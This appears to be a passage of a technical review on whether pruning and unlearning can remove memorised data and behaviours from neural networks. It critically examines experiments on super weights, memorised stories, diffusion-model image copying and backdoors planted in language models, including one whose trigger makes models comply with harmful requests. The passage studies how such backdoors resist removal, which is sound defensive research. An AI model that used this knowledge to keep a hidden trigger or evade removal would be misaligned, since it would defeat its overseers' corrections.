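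Size alone does not identify super weights. Deleting the largest weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it did no harm, even though Qwen's largest weight (1.20) was bigger than OLMo-1B's (0.83). Qwen and Gemma might still have super weights that are not among their largest. But picking out big weights is not enough to extend the original finding beyond the few model families it covered.

A super weight is an extreme case of entanglement, so deleting it can't remove one chosen behaviour without damaging others. Weight decay doesn't guarantee that a network will spread its important functions over many weights.

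The neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found are closer to a concentrated behaviour. In Llama-3-8B, they replaced the output of a single neuron in layer 18 with its output on the opposite statement. This cut the model's combined margin for right over wrong verdicts from 7.78 to 3.67. In the other three models, doing the same to a pair of neurons cut the margin by slightly more than half. The swap both removes evidence for the right answer and adds evidence for the wrong one, so deletion alone would probably reduce the margin less. Even so, these models relied heavily on one or two neurons for this judgement, although dozens of later units also responded to it.

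## Can pruning cut a behaviour out?

In an ablation experiment, a researcher tests components they have already picked. To prune a behaviour, they first have to work out which weights to delete, often among billions. If the behaviour survives, it may be spread across many weights or have a backup, or the method may have deleted the wrong weights.

### Ways to choose what to delete

Deleting the smallest weights can't target a particular behaviour, though it can prepare a network for unlearning, as the next section describes.

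Other rules score components by how strongly they respond while the behaviour occurs. Wanda, first developed to compress language models, multiplies a weight's size by the usual strength of the input it receives. A weight of 0.1 that receives an input of 20 scores 2, whereas a weight of 1.0 that receives an input of 0.5 scores 0.5. To target a behaviour, a researcher computes the scores on inputs that produce it and deletes the weights that score unusually high. But a component can respond strongly without affecting the output.

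Gradient-based rules estimate how much the output would change if a weight or neuron were set to zero. A plain gradient can mislead because it measures only the effect of a tiny change. If a single weight supplies a phone-number signal of 1.0 and the threshold is 0.5, a tiny change to the weight leaves the signal above the threshold, so the gradient is close to zero. Yet deleting the weight would stop the model from reciting the number. Integrated gradients avoам this problem by averaging the gradient as a neuron's output rises from zero to its actual value, a path that crosses the threshold.

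A learned mask uses training to choose which parts of a network to remove. The network's weights stay fixed while training adjusts one number for each weight or component, and only parts whose number is above a cut-off are kept. This on-or-off step has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth version instead. Because training tests many deletions together, it can in principle find a backup that ranking components individually would miss.

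### What a pruning experiment has to compare

Heavy pruning can stop a behaviour even if the weights are chosen carelessly. Suppose the phone-number weights belong to a network of 1,000 weights, and someone deletes half the network at random. If ten weights of 0.1 supply the signal, about 62% of such deletions remove at least five of them and stop the recital. If a single weight of 1.0 supplies it, 50% of deletions stop the recital. With ten full copies of that weight, the recital would almost always survive, because a random half includes all ten only about once in a thousand tries.

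A pruning experiment needs a control that deletes the same number of weights at random, preferably from the same layers. If random deletion weakens the behaviour just as much, the pruning method is no better than chance at selecting weights that matter to it. The experiment also needs to measure other abilities, because a network reduced to outputting nonsense will lose the behaviour too. The fairest comparison is between deletions that weaken the behaviour equally, to see which does the least damage to other abilities.

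When pruning fails, the possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Shared contribution | The behaviour's signal weakens gradually as more of its weights go |
| Backup copies | The behaviour hardly weakens until the last copy goes |
| Entanglement | The behaviour stops, but other abilities suffer whichever rule picks the weights |
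| Poor localisation | A different selection of similar size works better |

Several of these can be true at once. Entanglement is the hardest to establish, because an untried pruning rule might separate the behaviour cleanly.

### Memorised stories and random strings

Ghosal and colleagues offered their entanglement theorem to explain an experiment on memorised stories. They trained language models on 20,000 short stories that appeared once each and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to 100 stories and repeated these 128 times instead. They used one method based on pruning and another based on integrated gradients to find the neurons responsible for the memorised text. After deleting those neurons, they measured how much the loss rose on the memorised text and on stories outside the training data.

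Both methods raised the loss on the memorised text, so the neurons they selected mattered to it. The pruning method had difficulty removing both stories and random strings. Integrated gradients did less damage to the model and removed the random strings very effectively, but was much less effective on the repeated stories. With both methods, removing stories harmed the model's other predictions more than removing random strings did.

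The random strings act as a partial control. They were repeated as often as the stories and deleted with the same methods, so a general sensitivity to losing neurons can't easily explain the difference. Entanglement can explain it, because a story, unlike a random string, shares its vocabulary and grammar with all the other stories. But integrated gradients may also be better at locating random strings, which could depend on more distinctive neurons. In that case, poor localisation of the stories would explain part of the difference.

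The comparison is also complicated because an equal rise in loss doesn't mean equal forgetting. The right target is the score of a network trained without the data, so a story's loss should rise only to that of an unseen story, and any further rise is damage. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 have a loss of about 10.8 each (the natural logarithm of 50,000) if the model has never seen them, so their loss can rise much further than a story's without any damage.

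Ghosal and colleagues also observed that the losses on repeated and unseen stories fell together during training. They take this as a sign that memorisation and general ability are closely linked. This is weak evidence that the two are entangled, since a network can learn two things at the same time in different weights.

### When only one method finds the weights

Trying many methods on the same network is a direct way to detect poor localisation. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2025) compared eleven methods, five that delete neurons and six that delete individual weights. They built TinyMem, a set of small models with two kinds of unwanted behaviour planted in them. The first was reciting altered passages, and a model counted as having memorised a passage if it continued the normal opening with the altered text. The second was a backdoor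 that made the model repeat a single token after a trigger.

The table shows some of their results for a language model with four layers, with perplexity on ordinary text as the measure of damage.

| Method | Altered passages recited | Perplexity | Backdoor success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 13% | 56.9 | 100% | 63.2 |
| Integrated gradients (neurons) | 0% | 64.5 | 100% | 63.1 |
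| Activation (neurons) | 0% | 58.9 | 100% | 63.2 |
| Greedy gradient search (weights) | 0% | 70.9 | 95% | 105.2 |
| Subnet, a learned mask (weights) | 0% | 60.4 | 97% | 109.8 |
| Balanced Subnet (weights) | 0% | 57.2 | 0% | 71.9 |

The neuron-deleting methods all removed the altered passages but left the backdoor working perfectly. Only Balanced Subnet removed the backdoor. Like Subnet, it trains a mask to find the weights that the unwanted behaviour depends on, but it adds a penalty for choosing weights the model also needs for other text. Subnet, which lacks this penalty, raised perplexity by about 74% and hardly affected the backdoor, while Balanced Subnet raised perplexity by 14%.

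This comparison separates the explanations better than most pruning experiments do. Deleting one set of weights stopped the backdoor and left a working model, so the other ten methods failed at localisation. The neuron methods left perplexity almost unchanged, which suggests that their settings deleted little of importance, while the gradient search and Subnet did a lot of damage in the wrong places. The remaining 14% degradation could come from entanglement or from an imperfect mask, and the comparison doesn't show which.

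The same type of backdoor was much easier to remove from TinyMem's mathematical models, which continue number sequences. Deleting neurons chosen by integrated gradients cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.5% to zero and lowered accuracy on normal sequences only from 97.0% to 95.5%. So the ease of removing a backdoor depends on the network and its task as well as the behaviour. Sakarvadia and colleagues trained these four-layer models with a penalty on squared weights, but the results don't show what difference the penalty made.

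They then pruned Pythia-2.8B, which could recite 53% of a set of passages from its training data. Three methods left it reciting 9% to 10% of them:

| Method | Passages recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 53.5% | 22.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 9.1% | 23.0 |
| Activation | 8.9% | 27.9 |
| Subnet | 9.9% | 30.1 |

Methods that produced nearly equal forgetting raised perplexity by anywhere from about 1 to about 8. Most of the damage from Subnet came from its choice of weights, so testing Subnet alone might have wrongly suggested that recitation and general language ability were deeply entangled. Because the results compare methods only at their best settings, they don't show whether recitation faded gradually, as it would if many weights each contributed part of it, or stopped when the last backup was removed.

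### One image, many deletion sets

A rule that chooses what to prune by scoring activity depends on the input that produces the activity, and this matters a great deal for image generators. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used open model, memorised some of its training images and reproduces them almost exactly when given their captions.

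Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, tested two pruning methods said to remove memorised images. NeMo deletes neurons that respond unusually strongly to a memorised caption, after checking each one's influence on the copying. The other method uses Wanda to delete about 1% of the weights in certain layers. After pruning, they adjusted the text embedding for 50 steps, without changing any weights, to make the model produce the supposedly deleted image. They counted an image as reproduced if at least one of ten attempts was nearly identical to it.

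| Model | Reproduced from the caption | Reproduced from an adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda | 0% | 72% |

The unpruned model reproduced 98% of the images from their captions. The same 50 steps of adjusting the embedding almost never reproduced images that the model had not memorised, and forcing it to copy an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps. The details therefore came from the pruned models, which still contained most of the images, and not from the adjusted embedding.

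Kowalczuk and colleagues then took one memorised image and found 100 embeddings that produce it, each from a different random start. For every embedding, they recorded which weights each method would delete. They measured the overlap between two deletion sets as the number of weights in both, divided by the number in either. Wanda's overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was about 0.6 in the first of the layers it examines, where it finds most of the weights to delete. It was higher in the other layers, partly because two empty sets count as a perfect match. Deletion sets for the same image overlapped about as much as sets for different images.

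They conclude that the model doesn't store a memorised image in a small, fixed set of weights. The evidence for this is less direct than it seems. Two random selections of 1% of the weights would overlap by only about 0.005, so even 0.3 would be far above chance. The deletion sets may share a core, which the model could use for memorised images in general. More importantly, embeddings that start far apart will activate different neurons on the way to the same image, so a rule that scores activity may find only the route from one embedding. Deleting that route leaves the others as backups, even if they all lead to a single store. Deleting only the weights that all 100 sets share would help to distinguish a single store from a widely spread one.

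Stronger pruning with Wanda, which deleted 10% of the weights, stopped the model from generating the images even from adjusted embeddings, but badly damaged its ability to generate other images. Repeating NeMo on newly found embeddings still didn't work. By itself, the damage from Wanda might suggest that the images couldn't be separated from the model's general ability.

However, Kowalczuk and colleagues also fine-tuned all the model's weights to produce similar but different images from the adjusted embeddings. After this, newly adjusted embeddings reproduced only 2% of the memorised images, and general image quality did not suffer. The memorised images were therefore separable from the rest of the model, though not by either pruning method, much like the two behaviours that shared eight neurons in the earlier example.

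### Why removing unrelated heads stops recitation

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) found that deleting attention heads for a reason unrelated to recitation still had a large effect on it. The effect should have been small if recitation depends on particular weights that are hard to find. They trained an on-or-off gate for every attention head of GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. The training objective rewarded switching heads off, as long as the model still predicted text from Wikipedia (the WikiText benchmark) or the last words of short passages (LAMBADA) as well as before. Memorised passages were not used to choose which heads to switch off.

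They then gave each model the first 32 tokens of passages it had memorised and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. As a control, they removed the same number of heads, chosen at random, and averaged the results over five such selections.

| Model and benchmark | Heads removed | Passages still recited (chosen heads) | Passages still recited (random heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, WikiText | 729 of 1,200 | 9% | 6% |
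| Pythia-2.8B, WikiText | 396 of 1,024 | 14% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B, WikiText | 374 of 1,024 | 18% | 24% |
| Pythia-2.8B, LAMBADA | 249 of 1,024 | 35% | 37% |
| Pythia-6.9B, LAMBADA | 244 of 1,024 | 36% | 38% |

The table omits GPT-2 XL with LAMBADA because its control looks unreliable. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report identical random-deletion counts for GPT-2 XL under both benchmarks at all three passage lengths, even though one control removed 729 heads and the other 558.

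Deleting random heads reduced recitation nearly as much as deleting the chosen ones, and in GPT-2 XL slightly more, so most of the effect came from the number of heads removed. But the choice of heads greatly affected perplexity on the WikiText benchmark. Deleting the chosen heads improved GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 10.1 to 9.2, whereas deleting random heads raised it to 147. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro point out that a model this badly damaged will fail to recite anything, so only deleting the chosen heads offers a useful trade-off.

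But they measured each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark used to select its heads. A perplexity better than the intact model's suggests that the gates had partly specialised the network for WikiText. A head that is redundant for predicting Wikipedia articles may be important for other text, including the passages the model had memorised. Without a test on other kinds of ordinary text, it isn't clear how much of the lost recitation was due to general damage.

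The exact-match test also fails a continuation for a single wrong token, so a low error rate can greatly reduce the score. If pruning gives each token an independent 5% chance of being wrong, only 19% of 32-token continuations will be entirely correct (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). After the WikiText pruning, GPT-2 XL still recited 23% of passages when the opening and the continuation were each 50 tokens long. If errors were independent, that would require it to get about 97% of tokens right. A network can therefore fail most exact-match tests while its memory of each passage remains largely intact. With 16-token openings, GPT-2 XL recited 6% of passages, even though it had fewer tokens to get right, so a longer prompt probably helps it retrieve what it has stored.

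A benchmark average can also hide errors on the tokens that recitation depends on. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) compared the probability a model gives each token with that given by a reference model that had seen the passage less often. In their example, any competent model can predict "is" after "Alice's phone number", but only one that has seen the text can predict the digits. Across twelve combinations of models and datasets, the top 10% of tokens accounted for 30% to 89% of the model's total advantage over the reference. Errors on those tokens would end a recitation but hardly change the average.

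Zhang and colleagues use this to suppress recitation without deleting anything. Their method adjusts a layer's activity only at tokens where a detector responds strongly, and they report that it works about as well as strong existing methods. They also warn that a large advantage at a single token can come from legitimate learning.

Some evidence suggests that recitation in these models depends on many heads at once. When Pythia-2.8B processed memorised text, its heads put nearly all their attention on a single earlier token 1.4 times as often as when it processed other text, and they tended to focus on the same one. The logit of the model's first-choice token exceeded that of its second choice by 8.8 on average, compared with 2.0 on other text. Removing 39% of the heads cut this lead from 8.8 to 3.6 on memorised text, but only from 2.0 to 1.9 on other text. This is roughly what would happen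 if many heads contributed to the lead on memorised text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro stress that these measurements are correlations and don't show that the sharp attention causes the confident predictions.

They also infer that recitation is distributed because the two benchmarks selected different heads and removing either set suppressed it. But a chain in which every head is essential would give the same result, since almost any large deletion would break it. The random control is evidence against many single heads each being able to retrieve a passage alone, because some of them would usually survive the loss of 61% of the heads. The experiment can't exclude backups that each need several heads, because most of those would fail after such a large deletion.

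### Do backdoors sit in dormant neurons?

Early researchers assumed that backdoors would be easy to cut out. Fine-Pruning, a 2018 defence, was based on the idea that a backdoor uses neurons that stay dormant on ordinary inputs. The defender deletes the least active neurons first, then briefly retrains the network to restore its accuracy. If this idea were right, a defender could remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger and with little harm to the network's other behaviour.

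Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, tested the deletion stage on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses. A change in the timing of the input triggered the backdoor. They deleted neurons from a layer near the output, least active first, until accuracy on normal inputs had fallen by about four percentage points. In three of six combinations of dataset and network design, the backdoor worked as well as before. In the other three, its success rate fell by 12, 25 and 28 percentage points on average, but the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers don't treat the larger drops as reliable.

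They attribute the failure to entanglement, meaning that the network learns the trigger with neurons that also process normal inputs. Their test can't confirm this, because a backdoor could instead depend on neurons that are active on normal inputs without being useful for them, or on neurons in another layer. In either case, the method would fail because it pruned the wrong neurons. The result does show that inactivity on normal inputs is an unreliable guide to where these backdoors are.

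In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version of the old assumption on language models. They expected pruning to destroy a backdoor before it destroyed general abilities, because general abilities would be spread redundantly across the network, while backdoors, which come from narrow fine-tuning, would be concentrated. They pruned backdoored versions of six models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The five strategies removed attention heads, layers of neurons, the smallest weights in the whole network, the smallest weights within each layer, or random weights. Each strategy removed 0%, 10%, 50% or 90%.

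The results cover two behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the other, it made the model's answers strongly negative in tone. General knowledge was measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 0.25. The table shows the results of pruning 50%, with the share of each original value that remained. For MMLU, this share counts only the part of the score above guessing.

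| Behaviour and what was pruned | Backdoor success | Share left | MMLU score | Share left above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, heads | 21% to 10% | 48% | 0.58 to 0.44 | about 58% |
| Compliance, layers of neurons | 21% to 7% | 33% | 0.58 to 0.44 | about 58% |
| Compliance, single weights | 21% to 2% | 10% | 0.58 to 0.30 | about 15% |
| Negative tone, heads or layers | 46% to 26% | 57% | 0.58 to 0.44 | about 58% |

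Hughes and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis holds for the compliance backdoor when heads or layers are pruned, but fails for the negative-tone backdoor, which declined at the same rate as general knowledge. They compared the compliance results with the total MMLU score, about 75% of which remained. If the score expected from guessing is subtracted, the gap between compliance and MMLU is clear only for layers of neurons.

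These results are averaged over all the models, so they don't show whether the hypothesis holds for some models and fails for others. The averages also include models in which the backdoor barely worked to begin with. Even the strongest negative-tone backdoor succeeded only 5% of the time in the 7-billion-weight model and 8% in the largest, compared with 71% to 85% in the other four. In the 12-billion-weight model, the version with the strongest backdoor complied with 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so some of the 21% average compliance may not be due to the trigger.

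The two behaviours also require different levels of ability from a damaged model. Complying means writing a coherent harmful answer, which becomes harder as general ability declines, while an answer counts as negative if another language model rates it as very gloomy. This could explain the strangest result, that removing 90% of the network raised the negative-tone backdoor's success rate to between 61% and 81% while MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. Hughes and colleagues say the backdoor persists and sometimes grows stronger, but a model this damaged might produce text that the judge calls negative even without the trigger. Supporting their claim would require a comparison with the same pruned model on inputs without the trigger.

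None of the five strategies selects weights by their effect on the backdoor, so the experiment compares how well backdoors and general knowledge withstand broad damage. A backdoor that survives this damage might still depend on a small set of weights that a targeted search could find. TinyMem's language model contained such a set, but finding it with Balanced Subnet required examples of the backdoor in action, which aren't available to a defender who doesn't know the trigger.

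## Is a behaviour harder to unlearn when the network has weights to spare?

Pruning fails when the researcher deletes the wrong weights. Unlearning by further training doesn't require the researcher to choose which weights to change, because the gradient reaches every weight that affects the behaviour. Suppose each training step lowers the phone-number signal by reducing every contributing weight by 0.01. The model stops reciting the number when the signal falls to 0.5.

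| Arrangement | Starting signal | Steps until the recital stops |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1.0 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Ten weights of 0.1 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Ten copies of 1.0 | 10.0 | 95 |

Sharing this behaviour across ten weights makes it ten times faster to unlearn, because each step changes all ten. Only full backup copies slow unlearning down. But in a real network, the same steps also change other behaviours that use those weights, so an unlearning method needs some way to protect those behaviours.

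### What the methods minimise

Most unlearning methods for language models start from the trained weights and minimise

forget loss + α × retain loss

The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain data, and α sets how much it counts. At each step the method takes a few forget examples and a few retain examples, computes both losses and moves the weights to lower the total. Without the retain term, gradient ascent usually seriously damages the model's general ability.

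The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Let p be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the unwanted answer. Gradient ascent minimises log p, which has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing p down long after the model has stopped giving the answer. GradDiff (gradient difference) adds a retain term to gradient ascent.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits the push. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but treats the forget data as rejected answers and uses no preferred ones. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, used a simplified version called SimNPO. Leaving out an adjustable offset, its forget loss is

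(2/β) × log(1 + p^β)

where β is a setting. This loss can't fall below zero, and its push on log p weakens as p falls. With β = 1 the push is 2p/(1 + p):

| Probability per token (p) | Push from gradient ascent | Push from SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |

Refusal training instead teaches the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget data.

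Representation Misdirection Unlearning (RMU) draws a random direction once, then trains the model to move a layer's activity on any forget text towards a fixed point along that direction. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal for every forget text. The retain term penalises the squared distance between the layer's activity on retain text and the original model's activity on the same text.

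### Retraining as the standard

How well a retrained network does on the forget data depends on what those data are. When Jia and colleagues retrained an image classifier without a random tenth of its training images, it still labelled about 95% of those images correctly, but it got none of a class right when they left out the whole class. They score an unlearned network by how much it differs from the retrained one on four measures: error on the forget data, accuracy on the retain data, accuracy on new images, and membership inference, which tests whether an attacker can tell from the network's confidence that an image was in the training data.

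An unlearned network can match the retrained network's loss but behave differently. In *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026), Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail removed a class of handwritten digits from small networks. Methods that reached the same loss on the forgotten class produced networks that differed widely in their outputs and in how often they recognised that class.

Zhao and colleagues also worked out exactly how far GradDiff misses the retrained model in the linear case. Suppose that it minimises the retain loss minus ρ times the loss on one forgotten example, with a penalty on squared weights. Its output on that example then differs from the retrained model's by

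ρk / (1 − ρk)

times the retrained model's own error on the example. Here k measures how distinctive the example is compared with the retain data, and the formula needs ρk to be below 1. With k = 0.5 and ρ = 1, GradDiff doubles the error. Setting ρ to zero removes the gap, so in this model any active push against the forget data overshoots the standard. But ρ = 0 reaches the standard only if training on the retain data continues until it has fully converged, which practical methods rarely do.

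### Prune first, then unlearn

The closest test of whether spare weights hinder unlearning comes from Jia and colleagues' 2023 study, which introduced the idea of pruning a network before unlearning. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They then deleted the smallest 95% of its weights and made the remaining network forget one class, by each of four methods:

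- Fine-tuning trains briefly on the retain data alone.
- Gradient ascent here has no retain term.
- Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights, in amounts that depend on their importance for the retain data.
- Influence unlearning estimates in one calculation how the weights would differ if training had left out the forget data.

The table gives averages over ten trials. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, from a retrained network on the four measures. For pruned networks, that retrained network is equally sparse.

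| Method | Error on forgotten class, dense | Error on forgotten class, pruned | Gap, dense | Gap, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 23% | 74% | 25.8 | 11.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 93% | 98% | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Fisher forgetting | 80% | 95% | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 88% | 99% | 5.4 | 1.1 |

Every method came closer to matching retraining in the pruned network. This was also true when the forget data were a random tenth of the images, though those gaps were already small. Fine-tuning's gap, for example, fell from 2.7 to 1.9. Pruning also lowered the retrained network's accuracy on new images from 94.8% to 91.8%.

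Jia and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. They consider gradient ascent on a single example and bound the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights. The bound is proportional to

η² × t × (distance the surviving weights moved in training) × (sharpest curvature)

where η is the step size and t is the number of training steps. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Deleting weights can only reduce the last two factors if everything else stays the same.

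The reduction may be modest, because pruning keeps the largest weights. If the weights started near zero and ended with values that follow a bell curve, the largest 5% account for about 28% of the sum of squares, so keeping only those reduces the distance to about 53% of its former value (√0.28). A smaller upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and networks with similar weights can behave differently.

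The experiment supports the bound least for gradient ascent, the method the bound describes. Gradient ascent improved the least of the methods in the table, and it lowered accuracy on the retain data (the other nine classes) more after pruning, to 87.7% compared with 92.6% in the dense network. Both retrained networks scored about 100% on the same data.

### Pruning hasn't helped language models

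In language models, the published evidence suggests the opposite. *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, used NPO to remove facts about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. They let unlearning update only the weights that Wanda, the pruning method from the previous section, would have kept. Unlearning became sharply less effective as they allowed fewer weights to change. They suggest that Wanda selects weights for general usefulness, whether or not the forget data depend on them.

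This experiment uses pruning to select which weights to update, so it is relevant mainly to how many weights can change, and less to how redundantly the model stores the facts.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested pruned models more directly. They applied three unlearning methods, including NPO, to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and varied the share of pruned weights from zero to 80%. The overall unlearning score fell as more weights were pruned, with each of three pruning methods. They argue that unlearning can't alter deleted weights, so it must make larger changes to the remaining ones, which does more harm to the knowledge the model should keep. But heavy pruning damages a language model even without unlearning, and an overall score can't separate that damage from weaker forgetting.

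One of their examples needs a different explanation. An unlearned model gave a wrong name for an author born in Baghdad, but after pruning it gave the right name again. Unlearning had finished before the pruning, so a shortage of movable weights can't have been the cause. Unlearning may have hidden the name with many small changes, which pruning then deleted. If a weight of 1.0 produces the phone number and unlearning adds ten weights of −0.06, the signal drops to 0.4 and the model stops reciting the number. Deleting the ten smallest weights brings the signal back to 1.0. We can't tell from one example how often pruning reverses unlearning.

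### Wider networks and larger models

A network's spare capacity can help or hinder unlearning, depending on whether the method uses the forget data. Suppose a linear network is trained to output 0.2 for a text it should keep and 1.2 for a text it should later forget. A network retrained on the first text alone would output 0.2 for both.

With only one weight and an input of 1 for both texts, the network can't fit both outputs, and the best compromise is a weight of 0.7. Fine-tuning on the retained text moves the weight to 0.2, the same value that retraining from scratch on that text alone would give. But lowering the forgotten text's output any further also lowers the retained text's output by the same amount.

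With three weights and the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1), as in the earlier example of a memorised text, weights of 0.2, 0 and 1.0 fit both texts. Fine-tuning on the retained text now changes nothing, because the network already gets it right. The memorised output remains because it depends on the third weight, which doesn't affect the output for the retained text. But a method that uses the forgotten text can lower that weight from 1.0 to zero and leave the retained text's output unchanged.

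Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, found a similar contrast in image classifiers. They varied the width of three network designs and tested five unlearning methods, tuning each method's settings for each width. They called a network overparameterised if it misclassified less than 0.1% of its training images and underparameterised if it misclassified more than 10%.

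They had two goals. For privacy, the loss on forgotten images should look like the loss on new ones, so that membership inference fails. For bias removal, the network should stop giving the forgotten images their old labels. Wider networks usually achieved a better balance between the unlearning goal and accuracy on new images. Some narrow networks also scored well on privacy, but mainly because they had memorised little that needed unlearning.

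For bias removal, width helped only when the method used the forget data. The one method that didn't, which fine-tunes on the retain data with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, did poorly in wide networks. This is partly because the test rewards misclassifying the forgotten images. A network retrained without a random set of images still classifies most of them correctly, so a method that imitates retraining should not score well.

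Alon and Dar also used grids of artificial inputs, some near the forgotten images and some far from them, to compare each classifier's answers before and after unlearning. Wide networks usually changed more of their answers near the forgotten images and fewer elsewhere. This matches the three-weight example, in which spare capacity lets a network change one output without disturbing the others.

Krishnan and colleagues trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million weights, on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions covering half of the people. They then used question-and-answer pairs to make the models forget one fact, such as the employer, about some of the other people. Afterwards, larger models answered fewer of these questions correctly than smaller ones but could still complete more of the original biographies. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete erasure becomes harder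 as models grow. But the unlearning did not target the biography text, so the larger models may have changed more narrowly, as Alon and Dar's wide classifiers did.

How often a fact was repeated also affected unlearning. In the smallest model, gradient ascent reduced correct answers to below 20% both for biographies that had appeared ten times as often and for the others. But the model still scored about 20 percentage points higher at completing the more frequent biographies. Refusal training left biography completion at 98% or higher in both groups. Rarer facts, such as the capitals of less-discussed countries, were also easier to unlearn from OLMo-7B. More repetition could create more copies of a fact or strengthen a single copy, and these experiments can't distinguish the two.

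Other comparisons between model sizes give conflicting results. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) reports that after unlearning with NPO, a vision-language model with 7 billion weights still gave 22% of the forgotten answers exactly, while the 13-billion-weight version gave 36%. It attributes the difference to more redundant storage, but the scores alone can't establish that. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that models of different sizes forgot about the same amount, but larger ones kept more of their other abilities. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), larger models leaked less about Harry Potter after unlearning, but with one of the two methods they leaked more about politicians. Unlearning therefore isn't reliably harder in larger models, and a model's size doesn't measure how widely it spreads a behaviour.

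### Curvature and the similarity of examples

In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) explain resistance without counting the weights involved in a behaviour. They assume that the network fits every training example so well that each example's gradient is zero. Gradient ascent then cannot change the weights until something else displaces them slightly. Later updates may enlarge this displacement, moving the weights away from the trained solution, or shrink it, in which case the weights return to that solution and unlearning fails.

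At each step, the method takes random batches of about B retain examples and B forget examples. It lowers the retain loss with weight 1 − a and raises the forget loss with weight a. If there are R retain examples and F forget examples, the displacement grows without limit when

h ≥ √2 × c / (η × N)

N = (1 − a) × F × √(R/B − 1) + a × R × √(F/B − 1)

Here h is the sharpest curvature of a weighted average of the retain and forget losses, η is the step size, and N reflects the randomness of the batches. The coherence c is high when the losses on different examples curve in the same directions.

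The weights leave the trained solution if the loss is sharply curved, the steps are large or the batches are noisy, unless the examples are too similar. When a forget example resembles the retain examples, lowering the retain loss cancels much of the increase in the forget loss. With 50 examples in each set, N is 50 for batches of 25 and 150 for batches of 5, so with the smaller batches the weights leave the solution at a third of the curvature. The condition covers only instability caused by random batches, so it never holds when every batch contains all 50 examples, which makes N zero. In simulations with artificial curvature, the predicted boundary closely matched the real one, especially for batches of at least 10.

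Redundancy and coherence can give opposite predictions about how hard a behaviour is to remove. In the earlier example, behaviours A and B both used all eight neurons equally, but in patterns at right angles. A is spread as widely as it can be, so it should be hard to remove if spread explains resistance. But the losses for A and B curve in entirely different directions, so the coherence between them is zero and training on B does nothing to restore A. If A instead depended on a single neuron that B used in the same way, A would be concentrated but hard to unlearn without harming B.

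However, leaving the trained solution is a weak definition of successful unlearning, because the network could still lose its other abilities or end up far from a retrained network. The linear approximation also becomes less reliable as the weights move away, which is when the damage would occur.

Chang and Khanna also conclude that the more a network memorises, the more easily it forgets, because noise specific to each example leaves the examples with little in common, which lowers coherence. This conclusion agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that random strings were easier to remove than stories. But the supporting theorem compares only upper limits on coherence, one for data that are almost all noise and one for data that are almost all shared signal, and those limits differ by at most a factor of two.

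They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with three amounts of added noise, then raised the loss on a tenth of the images. After 450 steps, the average loss on those images was 2.5, 2.9 and 5.6, in order of increasing noise. The difference between the first two figures is well within the variation between runs. At the highest noise level, a network retrained without those images would probably also have a higher loss on them, so the faster rise doesn't prove that unlearning brought the network closer to that standard.

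### Why did pruning help the image classifiers?

Jia and colleagues' result has at least three possible explanations. Pruning might have reduced redundancy, left fewer weights that could change during unlearning, or already erased some of the forget data's influence.

Pruning can't help unlearning only by erasing what the network has learned. Jia and colleagues also tried SynFlow, which chooses the weights to delete before training, without looking at any data, when there is nothing to erase. Fine-tuning still made the pruned network forget more than the dense one. In a separate experiment, they implanted a backdoor by altering a tenth of the training images. Pruning alone left the backdoor's success rate at 100%, while fine-tuning after pruning weakened the backdoor, most clearly at 90% sparsity. Pruning alone could still have weakened the backdoor's signal, but not enough to lower the success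 rate.

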